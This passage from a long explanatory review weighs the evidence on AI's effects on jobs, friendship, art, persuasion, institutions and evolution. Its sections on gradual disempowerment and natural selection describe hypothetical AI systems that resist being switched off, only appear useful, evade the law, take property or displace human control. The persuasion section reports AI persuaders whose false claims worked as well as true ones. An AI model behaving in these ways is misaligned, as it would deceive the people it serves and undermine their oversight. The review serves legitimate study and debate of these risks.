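They found that unemployment among young graduates did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking, or hadn't started looking, raised the rate by almost two percentage points but did not change the result. They did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

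This is compatible with the payroll data. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a shop manager counts as a loss in exposed jobs but not as unemployed, and young people's employment did grow in less exposed occupations. The method is also better at finding a sudden jump than a slow deterioration. If AI had been harming graduates since 2023, most of Fairlie and Wu's comparison years would already include some of the harm.

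In June 2026, unemployment was 5.7% among recent graduates aged 22 to 27 and 4.1% among all workers, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But Employ America points out that graduates' position relative to other workers began to worsen years before firms used much AI.

### What would settle it?

None of this tests the long-run models. Restrepo, and Korinek and Suh, assume that wages adjust until everyone who wants work has it, so obsolescence would show up in pay rather than in mass unemployment. Even in Korinek and Suh's scenario of AGI in 20 years, labour market figures in the early years might look roughly like today's.

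Job losses would be ambiguous evidence too. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (November 2026) argues that they show up before job creation. An employer can stop hiring for an existing job immediately, while a new kind of business takes years to grow. Even a repeat of what happened in farming could therefore begin with a decade of poor job prospects for young people.

Wages and the labour share are more informative together than either is alone, provided that AI is also making output grow much faster.

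| Labour share | Real wages | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly steady | Rise | New work is keeping people scarce, as it did after farming |
| Falls a long way | Rise | Machines do most of the work but still make people more productive, or AI research is raising the value of all work |
| Falls a long way | Rise, then fall | Human labour is becoming abundant, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios |

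Pay in jobs that AI can't yet do, such as nursing and electrical work, may give the earliest warning. If that pay fell while output boomed, displaced workers would probably be crowding into those jobs.

It would also help to know whether new work goes to people or to AI, because horses lost out when new kinds of haulage went straight to lorries. Economists could track the tasks that firms have only recently begun to pay for, and record whether firms hire people for them or give them to AI from the start.

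Following the gap among young workers as they age could help identify its cause. If AI replaces only beginners' knowledge, experienced workers should keep their advantage, although fewer people will be gaining experience. If AI is also starting to replace what workers learn through experience, the gap should spread to people in their thirties and forties. If remote work caused the gap, firms that bring their staff back to the office should start hiring juniors again.

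## Could machines replace people as friends, artists and persuaders?

Even a healthy job market would not protect the roles people fill without pay. In *Will AI make us obsolete?* (2025), the computer scientist David Duvenaud argues that AI developers are on track to build better replacements for people as workers, artists and friends. He thinks this will happen by default if AI keeps improving, without any plot by the machines.

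AI has some social advantages that people can't match by trying harder. A chatbot is available at three in the morning, never tires of a subject and can adapt to one user's tastes, whereas a friend has a job, moods and other friends. *Artificial Influence* (2023) noted that an AI system trying to persuade someone can keep the conversation going for as long as that person likes, often at a lower cost than a human could.

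A person who spends an evening with a chatbot is unavailable to everyone else. Suppose two friends were both free every evening, and each now spends one evening in five with a chatbot, chosen independently. They are now both free on only 64% of evenings (0.8 × 0.8), so they have lost more than a third of their chances to meet. A third friend who never uses chatbots will find each of them busy a fifth of the time, and may try a chatbot too. Human artists could lose their audiences in the same way. But if people talk to chatbots when they would otherwise have watched television alone, nobody loses company.

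### Companionship

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship differ mainly because surveys define it differently. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 4% of American adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counts 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users", but this includes people who only used a chatbot to amuse themselves. A fifth of these companion users had turned to AI when lonely, which is about 5% of adult internet users and close to Pew's 4%. Of all AI companion users, 31% called their chatbot a friend, but only 11% would rather talk to AI than to friends or family.

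Companion use seems to be more common among the young. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have one. Companion users were lonelier than other young people, but Gallup couldn't tell whether loneliness had led them to AI or AI had made them lonelier.

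In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so something else, such as holidays or a change of season, could explain both results.

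In an experiment by Fang and colleagues, participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers adjusted for how people had scored at the start but did not control how long anyone used it, so people whose month was going badly may have used it more. At the same amount of use, people who spoke to ChatGPT were slightly less lonely than those who typed, but this advantage disappeared among heavy users. The average participant used the chatbot for only 5.3 minutes a day, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who talk to one for hours.

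In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) compared people who talked to Replika, a companion chatbot, with a group without AI. They found no significant overall effect on social health over three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes two experiments that compared AI with human company, though not with old friends. In one, an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as a human stranger did. In the other, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer helped more than the AI did, but the human pairs had briefly met in person, which may have given them an advantage.

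Harm might also take longer than a few weeks to appear. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

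This pattern is consistent with chatbots displacing human contact, but the effect was small. A user one standard deviation more engaged than average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower because of less contact with people. The second survey measured chatbot use and in-person contact at the same time, so it can't show which changed first. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not take part in it.

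These studies would miss much of the harm to other people, because they measure only the chatbot users. If a student stops coming to dinner, the experiment records the student's loneliness but not their friends'. Researchers could measure both by giving chatbots to everyone in some student residences and nobody in others. For now, surveys suggest that people are worried. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) found that 49% of adults under 30 think chatbots do more to hurt than help lonely people who use them, while 23% think the opposite. Younger adults are also more likely than older ones to use chatbots for emotional support.

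China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The *South China Morning Post* reported beforehand that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised humanlike agents.

### Art

Machines might replace artists more easily than friends, because people can enjoy a picture without knowing who made it. In late 2024 a blogger posted 50 pictures, 26 of them from AI image generators, and asked readers which were made by humans. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed answers from 11,123 people. The median respondent got 60% right, when guessing would give 50%, and the two pictures most often named as favourites were both AI-generated. Even among the respondents most negative about AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, compared with the 52% expected from random choice.

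People also tended to assume that a human had made the picture they liked best. They judged their own favourite to be human work 76.6% of the time, while other respondents said this of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. The difference was similar for AI and human pictures. People may conclude that a person made a picture because it moved them, or they may enjoy a picture more once they believe a person made it. This test can't show which explanation is right.

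Experiments can test the second explanation by showing people the same work but telling them different things about who made it. Chen and colleagues review several in which people liked a painting less, and found it less beautiful and profound, when researchers told them that AI had made it. In one, this happened even though participants said they couldn't tell the AI and human works apart. *Prompting the E-Brushes* (2024) describes four studies with 1,708 participants, in which the effect was larger among people who strongly believed that creativity was unique to humans.

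The evidence on price is weaker. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by humans, but people who say this may still buy the cheaper picture. A better test would be to sell the same print for real money under two labels, human-made and machine-made.

There is a good case that the premium for human work will last, because it depends on who made the work, which no improvement in AI can change. A perfect copy of a Vermeer is worth far less than the original, and people still pay extra for hand-knotted carpets even though factories have long made cheaper ones. Human chess has kept its audience too. If AI pictures become almost free, pictures made by people might even gain value from being rare.

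The strongest argument that the premium will fade is that buyers can't reward human work unless they can recognise it. In the blogger's test, between a third and two fifths of respondents at every level of enthusiasm for AI art had as their favourite an AI picture that they believed was human. AI pictures can therefore benefit from the preference for human art, at least when nobody labels them. If false labels became common, buyers might stop trusting any labels. People who grow up with AI-generated songs and pictures may also be less likely to see creativity as uniquely human, and so care less who made a work.

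The premium on human-made art will probably survive for some kinds of art and disappear for others. Someone at a concert can see the musicians, and someone who commissions a portrait can meet the painter, but hardly anyone asks who composed the music in a lift or drew the picture on a cereal box. A lasting premium might therefore support far fewer artists than work today, and it would offer only limited reassurance to those who hope culture will keep serving people because it depends on them to continue.

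### Persuasion

Researchers have tested AI against some of the most skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

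| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After the debaters lost to the AI, Hackenburg and colleagues let them practise against it and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching did not significantly improve their results. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

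The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its average reply was 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

Across human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims changed more minds, but true and false claims were about equally persuasive. Participants were barely more likely to suspect persuaders of making things up when more of their claims were false.

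In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7p compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could survey again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign might get around this by having its AI talk to voters repeatedly, but nobody has shown that the effects would then last or add up. The experiments also used text conversations between strangers, and a voter might well trust a short message from her sister more than many claims from a stranger.

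AI could replace many of a campaign's canvassers and volunteers, because it can hold thousands of text conversations at once. A campaign now has to convince volunteers of its cause before they will try to convince anyone else, but an AI system can argue for a policy that hardly anyone supports.

### Performance and personhood

One way to tell what a social role depends on is to imagine learning that a machine had been filling it all along. If the discovery would make no difference to people, the role depends on performance, and AI can take it over by doing it better or more cheaply. If people would feel cheated, the role depends at least partly on being filled by a person.

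Persuasion depends mostly on performance. Participants in the experiments did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work that found messages were no less persuasive when labelled as AI-generated. Explaining a tax form and helping someone practise a foreign language also depend mostly on performance.

An apology's value comes from the regret of the person making it. Art's value can come from its effect on the audience or from the experience behind it. A song can fill a silence whoever wrote it, but a lament for a dead brother means less if nobody lost a brother.

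Friendship depends both on what a friend does and on the friend being a person. A chatbot can listen patiently and give good advice, but it doesn't give up an evening to be there, and it never needs help in return, such as a lift to the hospital. One respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey pointed out that AI gets no self-worth from how its user feels about it, and wrote, "Giving to others is a very important element in real relationships."

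People's need for a real person does not guarantee that they will keep spending time together. A chatbot can displace friends by taking up the hours they would have spent together, even if nobody considers it a friend. People might still believe that only a human can be a true friend, yet see their friends less each year because a chatbot is always easier to reach.

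## Would markets and governments still serve people they no longer needed?

People may still want each other's company after machines can imitate it, but businesses and governments deal mostly with strangers. A baker who doesn't care about her customers still feeds them because she wants their money. Even an indifferent finance minister wants citizens to be healthy and employed, because the state taxes their earnings. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen to these arrangements if AI could supply what institutions now get from people. They fear that people could gradually lose their influence over society without any person or machine seizing power.

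Their argument has five premises.

1. Large institutions such as markets and states serve human interests fairly well today, though nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
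4. Where institutions already reward things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Institutions affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others more likely.

They conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events and, in the worst case, to stay alive.

People influence institutions explicitly through votes and purchases. Institutions also have a reason to serve people because they need people's labour, taxes and cooperation, which is called implicit alignment. The argument that institutions could stop serving people assumes only that companies and ministries will keep replacing people wherever AI does the work better or more cheaply. It doesn't depend on AI wanting power.

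The second premise is the hardest to test. Kulveit and colleagues point out that implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. People could stop being needed and come to little harm if votes, courts and habit are the main things keeping governments decent. But if governments are decent mainly because they need people, votes may turn out to be much weaker than they look.

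### The economy

Firms make what people with money will buy, and most people get their money from wages. If wages fell towards the cost of the computing that could replace a worker, human customers would matter less to firms, which would sell more to one another. People may also let AI agents shop for them, and their purchases would then reflect their wishes less closely.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people decide how to spend 80 of them. After an AI boom it produces 10,000, and people decide how to spend 400. They are five times richer, but the share of spending they control has fallen from 80% to 4%. This is relative disempowerment, and many people would gladly accept it. But if AI firms want the same land and energy, they may bid up the price of food and housing. If those prices rose tenfold,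 people could buy only half as much food and housing as before the boom. If prices kept rising, people might be unable to meet their basic needs, which is absolute disempowerment.

Neither kind has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. It adds that depending on AI does not necessarily lead to permanent disempowerment.

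The shift could begin well before AI works alone. Sharma and colleagues, who looked for signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude, expect people to have to compete first with teams that combine people and AI. If the human members mostly approve what the AI proposes, the team's work may drift from what people would have chosen. Such teams could still win business from people working without AI, because they are faster.

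### Culture

Beliefs, stories and customs have so far needed people to spread them, and a belief that ruins the people who hold it tends not to last. The Shakers, an American religious sect, forbade their members to have children. They numbered several thousand in the mid-nineteenth century, and only a handful remain. AI systems could write, recommend and pass on ideas without eating, working or raising children, so an idea could keep spreading no matter how badly its human believers fared.

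Tom Davidson, a researcher who rejects much of the argument, thinks this is a great point. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he accepts that culture has had to keep people economically productive, and that this limit would disappear. He still expects people to control culture as its audience, provided they keep most of the money. He thinks those who choose films and ideas that help them flourish will visibly do well, and that others will copy them.

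Kulveit replies in the comments that this takes people's preferences as given, when culture largely forms them. Whoever produces most of what people read and watch will influence what they ask for next. The persuasion experiments give this some support, though the AI's effect on opinions mostly wore off within months.

Another commenter offers a more hopeful comparison with the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire despite his hostility to aristocratic power because no defender of the aristocracy was nearly as witty. AI would make witty writing easy to produce. Even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1% of AI-written material, that material might be about as entertaining as the other 99%, and people would probably prefer the side that flattered them. But people would have to come across it, which depends on who runs the recommendation systems.

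### The state

A government that needs human officials and soldiers has to consider that they may refuse orders they think are wrong. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, which had armed forces waiting nearby. Those forces did not fire, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. A government with automated police would not have to worry that its police might disobey.

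Elections could continue but give voters less influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and eventually what the law is. Officials might come to see human decisions as inefficient or a security risk. Voters could still replace the politicians, but the new ones would consult the same systems.

*AI Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a formal model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which redistribution, regulating automation and repression are traded off against each other. In the model, automation and repression are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more attractive. This is plausible because rulers have less reason to compensate displaced workers if they can put down protests, and they lose less by mistreating workers they no longer need.

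### How failure could spread

Money buys lobbying, laws determine who may own what, and stories affect what voters will put up with. In a 2025 post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that people who discuss his argument move the problem from place to place, like the pea in a shell game. They answer each failure by assuming that some other institution still works. If wages collapse, they expect the state to share out the wealth. If the state stops responding to citizens, they expect voters or public opinion to correct it.

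Davidson reasonably replies that institutions serve people fairly well now, so their influence on one another could just as easily keep them that way. How far a loss spreads depends on how much of it passes from one institution to the next. Suppose people start with 100 points of economic influence and 100 of political influence, and each loss in one causes half as large a loss in the other. An initial loss of 10 economic points leads to a loss of 5 political points, which leads to a loss of another 2.5 economic points, and so on. In total, people lose about 13 economic points and 7 political points. If each loss caused a slightly larger one, the losses would continue until people had no influence left.

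The fifth premise is therefore true but too weak to support the conclusion by itself. Nobody has measured how strong these connections are, and they could well differ between countries.

### The intelligence curse

Some governments have had income that hardly depended on their citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AGI to oil. Both take a lot of capital to develop, are likely to be controlled by a few companies and states, and can make their owners rich without making anyone else more productive.

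Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten an organisation's hold on power. A state funded by income tax gains from building schools and roads, and from courts that protect small businesses. A state funded by oil gains little from any of these beyond what it needs to get the oil to port. Economists call the poor growth and widespread poverty of many such countries the resource curse. The intelligence curse would be the same loss of incentive in a country funded by AI.

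This also answers the common reassurance that some jobs are safe because people prefer humans to do them. Drago and Laine say that schools would still need funding even if parents always wanted human teachers for their children. A government that expects no return from educated workers has less reason to provide it.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue for the average government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies rose to a similar share of revenue elsewhere, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse was beginning.

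They expect a resource curse from AI to be worse than the one from oil. Oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, and they have to prepare for the day when the oil runs out. AI could do the work of ministries and armies too, and it won't run out.

### What oil has done to governments

Political scientists have argued for decades over whether oil harms democracy. Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. He also found that it increases some kinds of corruption and, under certain conditions, is associated with violent conflict breaking out in poorer countries.

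Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disagreed. Most earlier studies had compared countries with one another, but an oil-rich dictatorship may also differ from an oil-poor democracy in its history, religion or neighbours. In the published version (2011), they called these unmeasured differences the most serious source of bias. They gathered data going back to 1800 to track each country over time, and found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil or minerals.

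Cause and effect may also run the other way. If war and corruption drive out every other business, a country will depend on its oil even if the oil did no harm. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) summarises research by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who found that countries with abundant resources tend to have better institutions and faster growth. They blame conflict and bad institutions for making countries dependent on those resources.

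Andersen and Ross (2014) then went back to Haber and Menaldo's data. They concede that there may have been no curse before the 1970s, but they find a pronounced one since about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then gained control of it, and oil wealth began to hinder transitions to democracy only after that. Ross was defending a finding he had helped to establish, but his explanation for the change is convincing, because oil money can't make rulers less dependent on their subjects until the rulers receive it.

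The finding is weaker evidence about rich democracies than Drago and Laine's comparison suggests. Oil seems to help dictators stay in power, but that doesn't mean it turns democracies into dictatorships. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

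Norway is the best-known example. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each inhabitant, and Norwegians are among the happiest and longest-educated people in the world. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy for decades, with competent and mostly honest officials. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) also counts Botswana, which is rich in diamonds, among the successes. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and employs most of its adults, so it never stopped needing its people. Its experience shows that good institutions can handle a windfall, but it doesn't show whether they would survive if the government needed nobody's work.

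Oman is a different kind of exception. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, is badly wrong to list it with Saudi Arabia and Venezuela as a state where oil has left most citizens in abject poverty. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 a person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s.

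| | Child or infant deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | The same, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's rulers faced a credible one and spent money on public services to keep the peace, while the president of Equatorial Guinea could keep the money for his own circle. Omanis therefore had leverage even though their government didn't depend on their work for revenue. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would help people under an AI-equipped autocracy, which could find nearly every plot early and put down uprisings with cheap drones.

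The change that Andersen and Ross date to the 1970s also raises the question of who receives the profits from AI. These go first to companies, most of them in the United States and China, and governments receive only what they tax. A government with no AI industry might lose its income from taxing wages and have nothing to replace it, which would leave it poor as well as less dependent on its people.

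### Armies and votes

Historians have proposed a similar link between being needed and having rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that European rulers needed men and money for their wars and had to bargain with the people who could supply them. In his account, those bargains helped create parliaments and civil rights over the centuries.

Britain in 1918 fits this account well. Near the end of a war that had conscripted millions, Parliament gave the vote to all men over 21, and to men of 19 and 20 who had served. It also barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was still drafting men under 21 to fight in Vietnam.

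Other cases don't fit this pattern well. The same British law excluded women under 30, including many who had made the shells. New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893 without a war. Tsarist Russia conscripted men of every class from 1874 but held no national parliamentary election until 1906. Being needed seems to strengthen people who are already demanding a say, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting one.

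People can apparently keep their rights after the original reason for granting them has gone. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and no group of citizens lost the vote as a result. But both governments still needed those citizens as workers and taxpayers, and AI might remove every such need within a few decades.

Being needed has not always kept people alive, either. One participant in the discussion of Davidson's essay argues that even terrible governments have mostly avoided starving or killing a large part of their population because they relied on its work. But the Khmer Rouge relied on Cambodians to grow its rice, and at least a fifth of them died under its rule between 1975 and 1979.

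### Would obedient AI be enough?

Davidson's main objection is that gradual disempowerment needs misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not do what the people it works for want. With aligned AI, anyone could have an adviser that invested their money well, represented them in politics and warned them if they were losing control. He thinks that because people are often selfish and incompetent, letting such systems make most decisions could give people more influence over how things turn out, and refusing could be a grave mistake.

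Kulveit answers that it matters whom the AI is aligned to. If a ministry's AI serves the ministry, it will pursue the institution's interests while the humans in charge sign what it gives them. If it serves the president personally, the republic has become something close to a dictatorship. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to hand over power voluntarily even if every system is aligned to its user, because those who hold back will lose to those who don't. A commenter on the post replies that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off, is suited to this very problem.

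Aligned AI would protect people who still have property, votes or some other leverage, and it would help them notice when they were losing it. It would do much less for people who had already lost it, just as an honest lawyer can warn a tenant that she is about to lose her home but can't save it if the law gives her no claim. One of Kulveit's co-authors also expects safer AI to perform worse, in which case competition could keep companies from using it even after researchers had worked out how to build it.

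### Would owners and rulers lose power too?

If machines do all the work and own nothing, all income goes to whoever owns the machines. Davidson concludes that some people must stay rich, and he can't see how systems that obeyed the heads of the leading states and AI companies would disempower them. He considers a future in which alignment is solved but everyone is still disempowered about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

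Kulveit replies that formal power can become empty. British tax collectors still work in the name of His Majesty, as they did around the thirteenth century. Medieval kings had a large say in taxation and spending, but the present king has practically none.

But another commenter objects that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II was deposed after doing the same. Once the French had executed Louis XVI as well, British monarchs had good reason to give up their remaining powers without a fight. If this is the right comparison, it suggests that AI would overthrow some governments by force and the rest would surrender, which is much closer to the sudden takeover that Kulveit and colleagues contrast with their own scenario.

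Ownership protects everybody else less well. A co-author notes that at the time of the 2025 debate, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Wages also act as insurance, because a worker who loses her savings can earn more, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry. If nobody could earn a wage, everyone would be in the pensioner's position and would depend on courts and governments to protect what they had. Davidson accepts that barriers to investing would concentrate wealth, but sees no reason why they would favour AI systems over people.

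Davidson is more convincing on this point, but his conclusion is still worrying. A few thousand people could keep their power while billions lost theirs, through the same loss of implicit alignment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Would people let it happen?

Gradual disempowerment would give people time to notice it. Davidson argues that society will understand the problem far better once it has begun, will have powerful AI to help, and can leave much of the work until then. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the process would stay gradual. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the strikes, protests and political movements that would counter it. He can imagine a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, facing organised resistance from people who have lost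 their work or autonomy.

Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong traditions of labour protection and market regulation, and China's government keeps tight control over its economy, so neither is likely to follow the American path. This seriously weakens any claim that disempowerment would be global, because people in one country could see what had happened in another and choose differently, unless competition forced them to do the same.

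Jedlička's historical examples are less encouraging. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He says the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, when employers still needed most of the workers. Jedlička has more hope for today's displaced workers, who are often highly skilled and may find it easier to organise. In 2023, for instance, striking Hollywood writers won limits on how studios could use AI.

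The writers won because the studios couldn't make programmes without them. A strike by people whom nobody needs puts no pressure on the employer, so if people wait for clear evidence of disempowerment before they resist, the most peaceful form of resistance might no longer work. They would still be able to vote and threaten revolt, but AI could make revolt much easier to suppress.

The people at the top would find it easier to act together, since there are few leading AI companies or states. One co-author doubts that they would, because cooperation creates gains with no obviously fair way to divide them, and some leaders may accept being rich and powerful for a hundred years even if their AI takes over afterwards. Another co-author asks why leaders would listen to honest AI advisers when so many now appoint bad human ones.

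### Trade with machines

Some people think that losing relative power would be no great harm. Matthew Barnett, whose essay on falling wages appeared earlier, makes this case in a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post about the paper. His example is the aristocracy, which lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, a change hardly anyone now regrets. Growth let new groups prosper without leaving aristocrats to starve. In his view, people and AI systems could likewise both gain from trade, even if AI came to control most of the wealth.

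The comparison leaves out the needs that the aristocrats shared with their successors. Factory owners and voters also needed food, clean water and secure property, so a state that served them served the aristocrats too. An economy run by and for machines would not have that reason to keep the air breathable or farmland under crops.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models when a machine that cares nothing for people would trade with them. The AI wants zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or steal it. If it steals, people can either do nothing or pay to take the zinc back and punish the AI. Suppose the AI gains 5 from buying, gains 8 from stealing without punishment, and loses 2 if punished. Theft costs people 10. If punishing the AI costs them 3, they will do it, so the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. If punishing it costs them 12, they are better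 off accepting the theft, so the AI steals.

Trade in this model therefore depends on people being able to enforce their property rights cheaply. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies run by AI systems and owned by humans, and considers whether such companies would hasten gradual disempowerment. It argues that AI will become a large part of the economy anyway, and leaves much of the protection against disempowerment to politics. Relying on politics is reasonable as long as voters still control the government when they need that protection.

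## Would natural selection favour machines over people?

Voters and owners can try to decide what AI is for, but under natural selection, variants that leave more copies than others become common whether or not anyone wants them. Samuel Butler thought in 1863 that people's use of machines played the role of natural selection for machines. Some biologists and AI researchers now ask whether selection could come to favour AI systems that do well without people, or at people's expense.

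### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (inheritance), and some variants must leave more offspring than others (differential propagation). The conditions don't require genes, so they can apply to software as well as animals.

AI systems vary widely. Developers have published a huge number of models, and users change them by fine-tuning, which means training them further on new examples. Users can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins.

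AI models also inherit traits from earlier models. A copied model is identical to the original, and the blogger bturtel points out in *Darwin's LLMs* that a modified one keeps most of its parent's traits unless fine-tuning overwrites them. Hendrycks adds in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that even a model trained from scratch resembles earlier ones, because developers reuse designs, data and training methods that worked.

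Some AI models propagate much more than others. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, the most popular have millions of downloads and the least popular have none.

AI meets all three conditions, but so do many harmless things. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, and Microsoft now promotes a replacement built on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Browsers are harmless because people do the copying, and they copy what suits them.

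The stricter idea of evolvable AI requires systems that copy themselves. They wouldn't have to be self-sufficient, since a virus evolves even though it needs a host's cells to reproduce. But who does the copying determines which traits spread.

### From competition to selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will weaken people's control over which AI systems spread. Firms and armies hand work to AI because it is cheaper and faster, and those that hold back lose to rivals. People check the results carefully at first, but after months without a mistake they check less and replace detailed orders with open-ended ones, such as "run the next marketing campaign". To carry these out, the AI needs access to bank accounts and control over other systems.

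Users also set different limits on their agents. A careful firm might tell its agents never to break the law, while a careless one might tell them not to get caught. The careless firm's agents can do everything the careful firm's can and more, so Hendrycks expects them to do better on average and other firms to copy them.

He expects other bad traits to spread in similar ways. If two systems work equally well, a company is more likely to keep the one that would be more disruptive to switch off. A system that only appears useful will also spread if buyers can't tell the difference. Once AI designs its own successors, many generations could pass in the time people take to raise a child, and human intentions could shape each one less than the last.

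Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whatever the motive. The lancet liver fluke, for example, is a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats both. The fluke intends nothing, but flukes that do this leave more offspring.

This definition of selfishness is very broad. Hendrycks writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly, but the same standard would apply to tractors that replaced farm workers. Showing that selection favours AI that displaces workers is much easier than showing that it favours AI that deceives people or resists being switched off.

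His evidence for a trend is also open to question. He describes a steady loss of safety as AI developed from Deep Blue, whose explicit rules people could inspect, to language models whose abilities surprise their own developers. But Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, cites Will Rinehart's argument that newer models score better on alignment tests, partly because developers compete on alignment too. They could both be right, since a model can become harder to inspect while behaving better in tests. In that case, how well we can judge its safety depends on how good the tests are.

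### How a small lead compounds

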